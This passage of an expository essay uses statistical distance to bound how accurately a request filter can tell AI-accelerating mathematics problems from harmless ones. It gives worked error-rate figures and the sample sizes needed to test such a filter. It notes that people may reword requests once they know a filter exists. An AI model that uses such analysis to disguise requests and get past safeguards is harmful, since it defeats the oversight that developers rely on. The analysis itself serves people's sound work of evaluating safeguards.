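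The same proof works for any number of forms. The gap between a filter's two rates is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over everything it blocks. This sum is largest when the filter blocks every x where P(x) > Q(x) and nothing else. P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size, and the largest gap is half of Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. A filter that makes random choices can't do better, because it counts only a fraction of some differences.

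If the two kinds of request look exactly alike, P(x) equals Q(x) for every x and the distance is zero. Any filter's catch rate then equals its false-positive rate, so a filter that caught 90% of the targets would also block 90% of everything else. In the illustration with 300 targets in a million requests, it would raise 900,000 alarms to catch 270 targets, the same proportion as picking requests at random.

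In less extreme cases, the bound limits which error rates are possible. A filter can't catch 90% of targets while wrongly flagging only 1% of other requests unless the distance is at least 0.89, and even then such a filter may not exist. With a distance of 0.5, a filter that catches 90% of targets must wrongly flag at least 40% of other requests. In the three-form example, the filter would have to block two-thirds of the plain mathematics to catch 90% of the targets, and would wrongly flag about 73% of the other requests.

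Better training can bring a classifier closer to the bound but can't change the bound. Adding files, past requests or an approved project description to x can change it, because the extra information can increase the distance but never reduce it. The distance can also change over time, because people may word their requests differently once they know about a filter.

Nobody has published an estimate of this distance for AI-accelerating tasks, but testing a filter would give a lower bound. If a filter caught 60% of abstracted problems and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless mathematics, the distance for those requests would be at least about 0.5. A poor result would not prove that the distance is small, since a better filter might find a difference that the tested one missed.

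Such a test would also need a large set of harmless requests. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 of them with no false alarms. The set would also have to include requests from people such as chemists and cryptographers, who need the same polynomials as AI engineers, because a low false-positive rate on ordinary chat would be weak evidence of how often the filter would block their work.
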